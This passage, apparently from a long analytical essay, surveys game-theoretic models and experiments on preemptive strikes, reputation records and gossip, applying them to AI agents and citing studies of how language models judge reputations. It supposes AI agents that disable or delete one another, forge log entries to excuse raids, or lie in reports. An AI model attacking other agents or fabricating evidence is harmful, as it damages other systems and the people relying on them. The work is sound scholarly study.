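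Neither improvement seems to have come from promises, since rising players announced what they planned to offer in the second stage, but this had almost no effect on whether declining players fought. When players could exchange messages, they often agreed to split the 20 tokens equally, either as 10 in the first stage and nothing in the second or as 5 in each. Among fixed partners, a war in earlier rounds made a later war more likely, so some pairs apparently fell into a habit of fighting. Fixed partners also kept the same roles throughout, while other players drew roles again each round, so having the same partner may not explain the whole difference.

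Abbink and colleagues also varied the cost of fighting among randomly matched players. The war rate was 71.8 per cent when fighting cost each side 1 token and 26.8 per cent when it cost 9. Raising the immediate cost of war therefore reduced it at least as much as having the players meet again.

In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013), two players each divide an endowment between earning income and fighting. If neither spends anything on fighting, both keep all their income. Otherwise a lottery picks a winner, with odds in proportion to what each spent on fighting, and the winner chooses how much of the loser's income to take. The loser still starts the next period with a full endowment.

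The 76 participants played ten periods with changing partners and ten with a fixed one. On average, they spent 63 per cent of their endowment on fighting when partners changed and 38 per cent when the partner was fixed. But 25 of the 38 fixed pairs never had a peaceful period and spent almost as much as strangers did. The other 13 became peaceful within the first five periods and mostly stayed so until the last one, when some players attacked.

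Only five of the 13 pairs were peaceful from the start. In the other eight, peace always followed a period in which one player spent nothing on fighting, which left it open to attack. After such a period, peace followed in 44 per cent of cases when the winner took relatively little and in 6 per cent when it took a lot. These shares come from only 33 observations, so they are imprecise.

In two further versions, losers could destroy their own income to keep it from the winner. Strangers then spent less on fighting, most clearly when losers could see how much the winner wanted to take before deciding how much to destroy. But the share of fixed pairs that reached lasting peace didn't rise significantly, and pairs were no more likely to make peace after a loser had destroyed a lot. Retaliation can make an attack less profitable without convincing either side that the other wants to stop.

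### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | What the loser faces afterwards | What the researchers changed | Effect of the longer relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBride and Skaperdas | Nothing for the rest of the match | Chance of further rounds | Choices to fight rose from 27% to 66% |
| Abbink and colleagues | A new round on the usual terms | Random or fixed partner | Wars fell from 57% to 37% |
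| Lacomba and colleagues | A new endowment | Random or fixed partner | Spending on fights fell from 63% to 38% |

The results most plausibly differ because of what happens to the loser. In the first experiment, a longer future makes removing the rival more valuable. In the other two, the rival comes back, so an attacker with a fixed partner must deal with someone who remembers the attack. Lacomba and colleagues draw the same contrast with work in which a fight permanently improves the winner's position.

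The experiments also varied different aspects of the future. McBride and Skaperdas varied how much future play there was. The other two kept the number of rounds the same and varied only whether players would face the same opponent again, so they do not directly test the effect of δ. Players also need some way to stop fighting. An earlier experiment with a similar game found little benefit from fixed partners. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that this was because its players had no fully peaceful outcome available and no chance to show goodwill after a fight.

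None of the three studies varied only the loser's fate, so the explanation rests partly on theory. The comparison with Dal Bó comes closest because the chances of continuation are identical, but the payoffs also differ. All the participants were people, so it is unclear whether language models would respond to the loser's fate in the same way.

### Patience when neither side is sure of the other

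The standard condition contains g but not l, because a peaceful agent's losses under attack don't matter if it is certain that no attack will come. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows how much changes when the agent is not certain.

In their model, two armed groups choose each period between peace and a surprise attack, and any attack starts a conflict with fixed payoffs. The value of peace varies a little from period to period, and each group gets only a slightly inaccurate private reading of it. A group attacks if its reading falls below a cut-off. A group whose reading is exactly at the cut-off has to allow for a roughly even chance that the other group got a lower reading and is about to attack.

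Let F be the total payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, W the payoff if both attack, S the payoff from being attacked while peaceful, and V the value of permanent peace. With full certainty, peace is possible if F is no greater than V. With private readings and equally armed sides, it requires

F + (W − S) < V.

F is the attraction of attacking a peaceful neighbour, and W − S is what an agent saves by not being caught passive, so the gain motive and the fear motive now add together. This holds even as the errors in the readings shrink toward zero.

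In the notation used here, F is 1 + g, W is 0 and S is −l, which gives

δ > (g + l) / (1 + g + l).

With g at 0.5 and l at 3, the threshold rises from one third to about 0.78. With l at 0.2, it rises only to 0.41. As in the one-shot game, k is an agent's loss from wrongly attacking, but here it equals the whole value of future peace minus 1 + g. The new condition requires k to exceed l. An agent that meets it attacks only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to attack. With g at 0.5, l at 3 and δ at 0.5, an agent easily meets the standard condition but still attacks if it sees more than about a 14 per cent chance that the other side will.

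The threshold is higher when a strike can disable its victim. If q is 0.8 and w is 1, and simultaneous attacks disable neither side, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.95, up from 0.78.

More destructive weapons can make peace easier or harder, depending on how sure the agents are of each other. Suppose new tools lower F from 1.5 to 1, W from 0 to −0.5 and S from −3 to −5. If the agents are sure of each other, peace becomes easier, because attacking gains nothing even today. If they are in doubt, peace becomes harder, because being caught passive is now much worse. F + (W − S) rises from 4.5 to 5.5, which raises the threshold for δ from 0.78 to 0.82. Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect weapons of intermediate power to make peace harder in this way. Weapons destructive enough to ruin both sides whoever strikes first make peace easier, since they leave little reason to strike first.

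Unequal strength can help for a similar reason. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side gains little by striking first, so both have less reason to preempt. But the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to make attacking it for gain unattractive.

The model also covers outsiders who stop a conflict after a delay and impose a settlement. Under certainty, the prospect of late intervention makes peace harder to keep, because the intervention would spare the attacker part of a long war. This result assumes that an attacker does worse in the war, after its opening gain, than it would under the settlement. The assumption fails when a strike disables the victim and the expected spoils are 1.2 per period. The attacker is then better off than under peace, and a settlement that restores the victim takes away some of that advantage.

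When each side is unsure what the other will do, even late intervention can favour peace, because it limits what a passive victim stands to lose. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that intervention always helps if the victim of a surprise attack would otherwise keep falling further behind the attacker, and that it helps more the sooner it comes. If the victim can recover and hit back, intervention may have to come early to help. An agent that has lost its credentials can't recover on its own, so a host that reliably restored such agents could make waiting safer for every agent.

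## What a record of past conduct must contain

When the same two agents keep meeting, each can remember how the other behaved. In a large population with changing partners, an attacker may never meet its victim again, so it faces no later penalty unless its future partners respond to the attack.

Agents can sometimes deter first strikes without any record of past conduct. Kandori (1992) found in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own experience. Wolitzky (2022) explains how in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory. Each agent holds back until someone attacks it, and from then on attacks every partner it meets. One attack sets off others, which spread through the population and eventually reach the original attacker. If the agents are patient enough, none of them has an incentive to attack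 first.

The threat stops working if a few agents always attack. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved this for a population in which each agent has a small, fixed chance of being faulty in this way. If the population is large enough, average payoffs come close to those of permanent mutual attack, however patient the other agents are. A healthy agent loses little by attacking everyone, because this has the same effect as adding one more faulty agent, which makes almost no difference to how the rest of a large population behaves.

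Recognising past partners isn't enough to sustain cooperation if each pair rarely meets. Cooperation becomes possible if partners can tell each other, before they interact, what they think of everyone else. Kandori showed that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. A record of past conduct is such a label, and its usefulness depends on what it contains.

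### Judging the act or the context

Much of the work on this question comes from biology, where researchers study why people help strangers. In most of their models, one agent can give up something to help another, who gains more than the helper loses, and agents with good reputations receive more help later. Refusing to help is milder than attacking, since it leaves the other agent no worse off. But in both cases, it is hard for an observer to tell whether the agent had a good reason.

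The simplest reputation rule is image scoring, in which helping improves an agent's image and refusing damages it, whoever the partner was. Standing rules also take the partner into account, so an agent can refuse to help a wrongdoer without losing its good standing. Suppose B attacks C without provocation, and A later attacks B to punish it. Both A and B lose reputation under image scoring, but only B does under a standing rule.

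Image scoring gives agents little reason to punish anyone. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, point out that a partner's image has no effect on an agent's own future. An agent must therefore be indifferent between helping and refusing if it is to help partners with good images and refuse the others. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help by mistake.

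Standing rules give clearer incentives but need more information. To judge A's attack on B, an observer must know whether B deserved it. If B had attacked C, that depends on whether C was in good standing at the time, which depends on how C had treated its partners, and so on. The biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight rules, now called the leading eight, that sustain cooperation despite errors. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out every stable rule for the case where all observers agree.

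### Recording what the partner did

Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for records that need less information than standing but still give firm incentives. A first-order record depends only on the agent's own past actions. A second-order record also includes what each partner did to the agent in the same encounter, but nothing about that partner's past. Biologists often use "second-order" differently, for rules that depend on the partner's reputation.

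In the model, agents meet at random, and each sees only its partner's record. New agents with blank records replace those that leave the population. The following rule then works with second-order records. An agent is in good standing if each of its past encounters was either mutual restraint or mutual attack. If both agents are in good standing, they hold back; otherwise both attack.

Suppose again that B attacks C, which is in good standing and holds back. B's record now contains a one-sided attack. A, B's next partner, sees this and attacks, and B attacks too because it expects A to. A's record gains a mutual attack, which doesn't harm its standing, so A can punish B without being punished itself. B gets 1 + g from the first strike and 0 from every later partner. If there are no recording errors, B therefore holds back under the same condition as in a fixed pair, δ ≥ g / (1 + g). The punishment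 also works if C doesn't survive, as long as the attack still reaches B's record.

Clark and colleagues prove that second-order records can support restraint for any positive g and l, if agents live long enough and errors are rare enough. Restraint can hold even if offenders return to good standing after a fixed number of mutual attacks, provided the number is high enough to deter and low enough that most agents are in good standing at any time.

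Taken literally, this rule also puts C in bad standing, because being attacked while passive is neither mutual restraint nor mutual attack. The general proof applies the same simple test to many games. In the game here, the community could stop penalizing victims without weakening anyone's incentives, since an agent that expects an attack already does better by attacking.

A more serious weakness appears when one agent can act before the other. Suppose B is in bad standing but visibly holds back before A chooses. If A attacks, A's record will show a one-sided attack regardless of B's past, so A should treat B as it would a passive agent in good standing. B then has no reason to fear bad standing. Clark and colleagues show that if agents can "jump the gun" like this, first- and second-order records support only what agents would do in a single encounter, which in this game is to attack.

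They defend their assumption of simultaneous choices by noting that it also covers cases where both agents must act before fully observing each other. That seems reasonable for many attacks on software, because an agent that is passive now can still strike a minute later. The assumption fits less well if an offender can prove it is harmless, for example by giving up its access rights.

The scheme works with any order of moves if the record also accounts for the partner's standing at the time. A's attack on a passive B then counts as punishment. Nobody has to trace the whole chain of past encounters if a central system stores each agent's current standing and looks it up at every update, but every agent then depends on that system being right.

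### Recording only the agent's own acts

First-order records are easier to collect, but they must penalise a first strike and a justified attack alike. To see what this implies, let m be the present value of what an agent loses when its record gains an attack. To hold back against a peaceful partner, the agent must lose more from the mark than it gains by attacking, so m must exceed g. To attack an offender that is about to attack it, the agent must prefer the mark to being hit while passive, so m must be below l. Together, these conditions require

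g < m < l.

If g is at least l, no value of m works. An agent then either attacks everyone or attacks no one, so a clean record brings no better treatment. Always attacking is the only strict equilibrium, that is, the only one where each agent loses by doing anything else. In the usual helping game, g equals l because a helper gives up the same amount whatever the partner does, so image scoring leaves agents indifferent at best.

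Even when l exceeds g, errors can prevent cooperation. Clark and colleagues find that first-order records can still support nearly full restraint if g is below 1 or l exceeds g + g², but that otherwise agents always attack. These results also require that no two partners could agree on another stable course of action that both would prefer.

| g | l | g + g² | Can first-order records support restraint? |
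|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes, because g is below 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | No |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.75 | Yes, because l exceeds 3.75 |

The limit at 1 comes from how quickly marks build up. Suppose a share d of the population are outcasts that attack everyone, while the rest attack only outcasts. Average earnings per period are 1 − d for an agent with a good record and (1 − d)² for the whole population. The difference, d × (1 − d), is the most that marks can reduce an agent's earnings per period. But an agent with a good record gains a mark whenever it meets an outcast, so it collects at least d marks per period. Each mark can therefore reduce its earnings by at most 1 − d, which is less than 1, so a mark can deter an attack if g is 0.5 but not if g is 1.5.

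Clark and colleagues overcome this limit with agents they call supercooperators. These agents are one mark away from becoming outcasts, so they do not attack even when their partner does. They then lose l, which lowers the population's average payoff and leaves an agent with a good record more to lose. Supercooperators also collect marks more slowly, so fewer agents become outcasts.

Supercooperators can't be too common, because attackers exploit them. With g at 1.5, an agent that always attacks earns 2.5 whenever it meets one. If supercooperators made up 40 per cent of the population, the attacker would average 1 per period, as much as under full peace, so their share must stay below that. If s is their share and nearly all the other agents are reciprocators, a mark can lower an agent's payoff by at most about (1 − s) + s × (l − g). With s at 0.4, this is 1.2 when l is 3 and 1.6 when l is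 4. Only 1.6 exceeds the gain of 1.5, which explains the last two rows of the table.

A high l thus helps in two ways. It makes agents willing to punish offenders despite the mark, and it allows a mark to carry a heavier penalty. In the model of Chassang and Padro i Miquel described earlier, a high l instead made peace harder, because neither side was sure what the other would do. Here, agents can tell from a partner's record whether it will attack. If records were too unreliable for that, a high l would probably make fear worse, as it did in that model.

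I don't expect the third case to carry over to AI agents. In the proof, agents begin by attacking everyone, start to reciprocate after a number of marks, become supercooperators after more, and end as outcasts.

Supercooperators also survive every attack in the model, but a real attack might delete an agent that had to stay passive to protect its record.

Even in the first case, keeping nearly all agents in good standing takes a complicated rule. Agents would have to look only at every Nth period of a partner's history, so that each mark counts in only some encounters. Clark and colleagues (2020) study a simpler rule, in which an agent becomes an outcast permanently after a set number of recorded attacks. Errors turn almost everyone into an outcast if the number is too low, while agents with clean records can attack freely for a long time if it is too high. The rule works only if g is below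 l / (1 + l), and that fraction is also the largest share of agents it can keep cooperating when lives are long and errors rare. With g at 0.5 and l at 2, at most two thirds of the agents cooperate.

### Refusing to deal

First-order records work much better if agents can punish without attacking. Suppose either agent can call off an encounter, which gives both 0.3. An agent gains nothing by refusing a peaceful partner, since it would get 0.3 instead of 1. The record can therefore omit refusals and count every attack against the attacker, without anyone having to judge which attacks were justified. Clark and colleagues call refusal an "unprofitable punishment" because it hurts the offender but no agent would use it to exploit a peaceful partner.

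Refusal punishes an offender less than attack does, so agents must be more patient for it to deter them. If everyone refuses an offender, it loses 0.7 in each later period. When g is 0.5, refusal deters a first strike only if δ is at least 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.42, compared with one third when later partners attack.

The result also assumes that refusing to deal with an offender protects an agent from it. An agent that declines to trade data with a known attacker is still exposed if both run on the same server and have permission to stop each other's processes. Refusal then works only if the host can separate them. Whether agents would keep refusing a profitable partner is a question about collective sanctions.

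An attack can become an unprofitable punishment if the attacker visibly gives up some of its own payoff. In the impossible case, with g at 1.5 and l at 3, suppose an agent can destroy 2 units of its own payoff when it attacks. Attacking a peaceful partner would then give it 0.5 instead of 1, so it has no reason to attack. Fighting back against an attacker would give it −2 instead of −3, so it still prefers to fight back. Any attack made with this sacrifice can then count as excused in the record. This restores restraint, although the equilibrium may fail the test that no pair could agree on something better.

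### What the model leaves out

These results are for a very large population whose members live long and make few errors. Clark and colleagues chose these conditions partly because they are the most favorable to cooperation. AI agents that exist for a single task don't meet them. In the model, all newcomers also start with the same blank record, and agents cannot erase or forge their records.

These results also depend on the restriction to strict equilibria. Wolitzky notes that cooperation is possible even when g is at least l if agents may be indifferent between their options, but other researchers doubt that such equilibria would survive small disturbances. Without errors, first-order records can also support full cooperation in some of the cases that the table rules out, because no agent ever gets a mark.

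In the model, the victim of an attack loses l but stays in the population. If attacks can delete agents, l must include everything the victim would have earned later. Agents would then be quick to attack a partner with a bad record, since a clean record is no use to a deleted agent. Any mistake in a partner's record would also be more dangerous to them.

The main results cover encounters between two agents, but *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of three in which each member can contribute to a common pool. Under all the most robust rules, agents in good standing contributed only if both others were in good standing too. But under 12 of the 128 best combinations of rule and strategy, a population could get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. This happened when agents in bad standing had little chance to regain good standing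 and observers wrongly condemned agents much more often than they wrongly cleared them. A record system for attacks would face the same danger if false accusations were common and nobody could regain good standing.

### A strike made on evidence that nobody can check

In the earlier case, agent A disables agent B after reading in a log that B is about to erase A's files. A first-order record contains A's attack. A second-order record also includes the fact that B was passive, and a record kept under a standing rule adds that B had a clean history. All of these entries would be the same if A had attacked B to take B's share of the processor.

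If both had attacked at once, a second-order record would have excused A. But a successful preemptive strike prevents the attack that would have justified it, so the community has to decide whether to accept A's log entry as an excuse. The models above don't cover this decision, but the payoffs from the one-shot game can show what behavior each decision would encourage. The numbers below are invented.

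As in the earlier example, let g be 0.5, l be 3 and the later losses from attacking a passive agent be 1.7. If the community condemns every such attack, the threshold for striking stays at about 29 per cent. Agents that see a lower risk wait, which protects innocent neighbours and gives everyone a reason to keep backups. But an agent that waits at a 20 per cent risk will be hit one time in five. An agent that correctly sees an 80 per cent risk strikes anyway and is punished like a raider. B can also schedule and cancel deletions to frighten A and go unpunished, because it never attacks. A third agent could plant a false log entry to make A strike B, damaging B and ruining A's record.

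If the community accepts excuses, the expected penalty falls.

| Chance that the excuse succeeds | Expected penalty | Chance of attack that justifies a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.70 | 29% |
| 25% | 1.28 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.3% |
| 75% | 0.43 | none needed |

An excuse that works half the time is enough to make agents strike at a 10 per cent risk. If it works more than about 71 per cent of the time, an agent gains by attacking even a neighbour it fully trusts, so raiders would fabricate evidence. Honest agents would also become more dangerous, because if A knows that B can strike on weak evidence and be excused, A has more reason to fear B. That fear can start the spiral of suspicion that Schelling described.

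Better verification would solve only part of this problem. Suppose the server signs its logs, so that forged evidence nearly always fails and genuine evidence nearly always succeeds. An agent that finds a genuine but harmless entry, such as a deletion B scheduled as a test, could then raid B with little risk by citing the entry as its excuse. To deter such raids, the penalty that remains after a successful excuse must still exceed g.

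The idea of a visible payment suggests a way to avoid judging evidence at all. Suppose the community excuses any first strike if the attacker gives up an amount F, whether or not an attack was really coming. Striking then pays when the chance of attack exceeds

(F − g) / (l − g).

The threshold is 20 per cent with F at 1 and 50 per cent with F at 1.75. An agent that strikes under this rule shows that it takes the danger seriously, because otherwise the payment would leave it worse off. The rule still fails if the agent misjudges the danger, or if its owner is rich enough not to care about F. It helps an innocent victim only if the victim receives the payment.

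A safer option is to condemn all preemptive strikes but let a frightened agent cut off contact without penalty. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, most players who acted under threat chose to disarm the other player rather than cause a loss, when they could do either. An agent that can block B's access to its files for the night has less need to disable B, and B loses little if the log entry was false.

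### When observers disagree

So far we have assumed that all agents see the same record and judge it in the same way. Glynatsi and colleagues also make this assumption and call it "a strong idealization". When agents keep private opinions, they can disagree about the same partner, and rules that depend on context can increase the disagreement.

Suppose D saw B attack C, but E missed it. When A later punishes B, D thinks A was justified, while E thinks A attacked an innocent agent. If F then attacks A, E approves and D condemns F. D and E now disagree about B, A and F because E missed one attack. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* gives this process as the reason the leading eight rules work less well when information is private and noisy. Image scoring avoids it because D and E both lower A's score for attacking, whatever they think of B.

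Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, calculated what this means for four rules in a helping game. All four count helping a good partner as good and refusing to help one as bad, so they differ only in how they classify conduct towards a bad partner. The last column gives the average level of cooperation, from 0 to 1, when all observers hold the same opinions.

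| Rule | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

When opinions were private, a rule close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while one close to image scoring still produced a moderate amount. A community that can't keep a shared record may therefore do better with a cruder rule like image scoring.

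Agents can reduce this problem by sharing their assessments. Clark and colleagues (2020) suggest that differing assessments would change their results little if, before acting, each partner learned how the other had assessed it. An agent that knows its partner considers it an offender can at least expect the attack. Second-order records have another advantage. They store what happened rather than a verdict, so two agents that read the same record and apply the same rule will reach the same judgement.

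AI agents may not all apply the same rule. Pires and colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models agreed on how to judge conduct towards recipients with good reputations, but they disagreed about refusing to help recipients with bad ones. Many also changed their answers depending on the setting or on the gender and apparent cultural background of the names. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, judged much like image scoring, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. An agent that met a partner with a bad reputation would therefore get a bad reputation from one of these two models whether it helped or refused.

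Instructions can change how models judge, though not always usefully. When Pires and colleagues told several models to maximise cooperation, all the models moved towards image scoring. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also started close to image scoring in the three-player game. When told that refusing can sometimes be justified, both models more often approved of refusing if the other two players were bad, but seldom if only one was, although the most robust rules require approval in that case. All these judgements concerned withholding help, and models might be more or less forgiving about attacks.

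Agents that learn by trial and error have a related difficulty. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed a single learning agent in a population that followed standing rules in a helping game. Four standard learning methods treated every partner alike whenever success depended on telling them apart. An action affects the learner's rewards only after others have judged it and changed how they behave, and these methods had trouble tracing that connection. A new method that models how the other agents respond reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. A record with enough context to separate a first strike from retaliation may therefore have little effect on agents that haven't learned to use it.

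## Whether recorded conduct changes behaviour in experiments

A record of conduct can deter an attacker only if the attacker expects others to read it and act on it, and can calm a frightened agent only if that agent reads it. Experimenters have tested both responses, first with people and more recently with AI agents. They have mostly used games where the worst a player can do is exploit a partner or refuse to help, and they call the peaceful choice cooperation and the other choice defection.

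### People who can look up their partners

In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) put 160 students into groups of four. Each round, a computer randomly paired the members of each group to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they got 25 points each, and if both defected, they got 10 each. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5. After each round there was a 95 per cent chance of another. Every student played in five groups, with new members each time. The experiment had four versions, which differed in what players could see and do.

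| What a player could see | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Only its own encounters, without names | 59.5% |
| Everyone's past actions, without names | 58.6% |
| Everyone's past actions, with names | 81.5% |
| Only its own encounters, but it could pay 5 points to take 10 from its partner | 74.2% |

The list without names made no difference, although in theory it should have helped. If players all defect once they see a defection anywhere in the group, the threat supports cooperation at any δ above 0.25, compared with about 0.44 when players see only their own encounters. But the players in the experiment seemed reluctant to punish everyone for one person's defection.

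Adding names raised cooperation by more than 20 percentage points. On average, players used the names to defect against people who had cheated them before, and tended to ignore what a partner had done to others. Groups lasted about 22 rounds on average, so each player met each of the others about seven times, and victims could often retaliate themselves. If AI agents used records in the same way in a large population, where the same two agents rarely meet, the records would do little to deter an attacker.

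Records had less effect in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008). Players met random partners in groups of 6 or 14, with a 90 per cent chance of another round. Some saw nothing about a new partner, some saw the partner's last action, and some saw the average payoff in the partner's last encounter. An average of 15 cents showed that one of the two players had defected, but not which one. Duffy and Ochs found little evidence that either kind of information made cooperation more likely. Without information, cooperation fell towards zero as players gained experience.

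The theory of records offers one explanation. Clark and colleagues showed that first-order records, such as a partner's last action, can't give firm incentives when g is at least l, and in this game both are 1. Their result is for very large populations, though, and small groups have other ways to sustain cooperation. The content of the records also isn't the only difference between the two experiments, since Camera and Casari used smaller groups, a longer expected future and a g of only one third.

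People do respond to a partner's conduct towards others in some simpler games. Duffy and Ochs describe an experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels in which one player could either give the partner a large payoff or keep a small one. When giving was expensive, players gave much less if nobody could see a score based on past conduct. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports that players in the same experiment cooperated more when they also learned how the partner's previous partner had behaved, which is information resembling a second-order record.

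Players may also want records without benefiting from them. Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, let members of anonymous groups pay either to see a partner's history or to create a public record that everyone could read for free. Players used both options, but they cooperated no more than groups without them. A record can show who defected last time, but it doesn't settle what everyone should do next, and these groups apparently never agreed on that.

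### Histories revealed without warning

In all these experiments, players knew in advance what others would see, so they could have changed their behaviour because they had read a partner's record or because they worried about their own. Cox and colleagues isolated the first effect by revealing histories that players hadn't known they were creating.

In the experiment, 264 students played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds with each partner. In each round, one player moved first and the other responded. After five partners, the students learned that they would play with five more partners and that some of their earlier choices would be visible. In one version, only second movers could see their partners' histories, while in the other, both players could. The difference between the versions measures the effect of showing second movers' histories to first movers, who risk exploitation by cooperating.

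In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, first movers cooperated in 60.9 per cent of rounds when they saw these histories and in 53.4 per cent when they didn't. Second movers were willing to return cooperation in 73.1 per cent of rounds with the histories and 67.5 per cent without them. Both increases could be due to chance, with two-sided p-values of 0.126 and 0.141. The theory they were testing predicts less cooperation when first movers can see the histories, because a selfish second mover can profit by pretending to be someone who always returns cooperation, and a history that reveals the pretence should end the first mover's trust.

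The result is clearer for first movers who had rarely trusted anyone in the first half. Of the 26 who later saw their partners' histories, 19 began to trust, compared with 10 of the 31 who saw none. Those who saw histories even cooperated slightly more with partners whose histories were bad, probably because they had expected even worse, since such partners had often cooperated in some games. First movers who had been trusting cooperated much less with partners who had bad histories.

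Publishing accurate records could prevent some first strikes made out of fear and cause others, depending on how dangerous agents thought their neighbours were. In the earlier one-shot example, an agent does better by attacking if it sees more than a 6.25 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack. Suppose it assumes a 10 per cent chance, then reads that the neighbour has attacked in 1 of 50 encounters, or 2 per cent. Even this imperfect record gives it a reason to hold back. An agent that had assumed a 1 per cent chance and then reads of attacks in 4 of 50 encounters, or 8 per cent, has a new reason to strike.

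In an experiment reported in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, participants cooperated less over 20 rounds with partners who had a bad reputation than with partners whose reputation was good or unknown. They treated partners with good and unknown reputations much alike. Reputation explained under 2 per cent of the variation in cooperation that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 18 per cent for the partner's strategy in the game, which was either generous or exploitative. Reputation may matter more in a first encounter, when an agent has no experience of its own to go on.

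### Language models that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would help strangers if the strangers could talk about them afterwards. In the experiment's helping game, no pair meets twice, so a recipient can't return the donor's favour. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff.

After each decision, the recipient posted a message about the donor that the whole community could read. The recipient could choose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and write what it liked. Before acting, each agent read these messages along with its own memories. Agents without gossip had the same instructions and memories but saw only their own encounters. The table gives the share of decisions to help when the game had no announced end and the discount factor was 0.99.

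| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Every model helped far more with gossip than without it, although results for the last three varied widely across the five runs. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. The runs were also short, as the scores imply that each agent decided only four times whether to help.

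Merely mentioning gossip in the prompt could have caused a change this large, by suggesting that the agents ought to cooperate. In Chupilkin's war game, public messages reduced attacks before the agents had read any of them. But several of Zhu and colleagues' other results suggest that the agents also responded to incentives. The agents generally helped more as the discount factor rose, especially the reasoning models. When agents knew which round was the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Agents also helped a persistent defector less and less as reports about it accumulated.

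The form of the messages mattered too. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced written gossip with ratings of 0 or 1 and didn't say which was good. Even when the ratings were explained, several models did worse than with written gossip. Written gossip can include context that a rating leaves out, but it is unclear whether the agents used that context to excuse those who had refused to help a defector.

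Zhu and colleagues contrast their work with two earlier reputation systems for language models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave agents centralised information about others' encounters, in a game with a fixed end where self-interested agents should never help. Ren and colleagues (2025) included some agents with altruistic instructions. In both settings, it is hard to tell whether agents cooperate because reputation makes it worthwhile. Zhu and colleagues' comparison tests this more clearly, but it relies on recipients' reports, and agents can lie.

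### Agents that learn from rewards

The language models could reason about reputation in words, but agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to the rewards it brings, have to learn the value of a reputation from those rewards. Lin and colleagues' method succeeded where standard ones failed. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in behaviour would change the learner's total reward, and adds no bonus for a good reputation.

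In the game, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. Each unit given lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, and the recipient then rates the donor. As an invented example, let c be 1 and b be 3. A learner that gives 0.1 less immediately gains 0.1. Suppose this lowers its rating by 0.08, and the next donor responds by giving it 0.04 less. The learner then loses 0.12, which leaves it 0.02 worse off overall. The method estimates each effect in this sequence and multiplies them.

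The learner estimated the links from public information alone and did as well as it did with direct access to the other agents' rules. It also learned to rate others to its own advantage without being told what a high or low rating meant.

All the other agents already followed a fixed social rule, so the experiment shows that a newcomer can learn to fit into a working reputation system, but not that a group of learners could develop one. The method also works most directly with actions that vary by degree, such as the size of a gift. Attacks are often all or nothing, and the method needs an approximation for such choices that biases its estimates.

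In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained whole populations at once and let the agents share opinions of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents, those without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds. How widely the agents shared their opinions made little difference.

However, Wu added each agent's reputation directly to its reward. Defecting always earned an agent 1 extra point per round, but an agent with the best reputation received 2 points more than one with the worst. Cooperating could therefore earn an agent more points even if its partners ignored reputation. This may also explain why sharing opinions mattered so little, since Wu's program averaged the agents' opinions to calculate each agent's reputation even when they kept those opinions private.

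In Wu's second game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. The apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all in areas that have been picked bare. Earlier studies found that agents without reputations eventually learn to use the beam to reduce competition for apples. Using it this way is a first strike for gain, although the victim later returns to play.

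In the versions with reputation, each agent saw the others in yellow or red, depending on its opinion of them. An agent lost standing if others saw it take one of the last apples or fire at an agent in good standing, but not if it fired at an agent in bad standing. This rule resembles the standing rules described earlier, but it permits some first strikes because an agent can be in bad standing for overharvesting without having attacked anyone.

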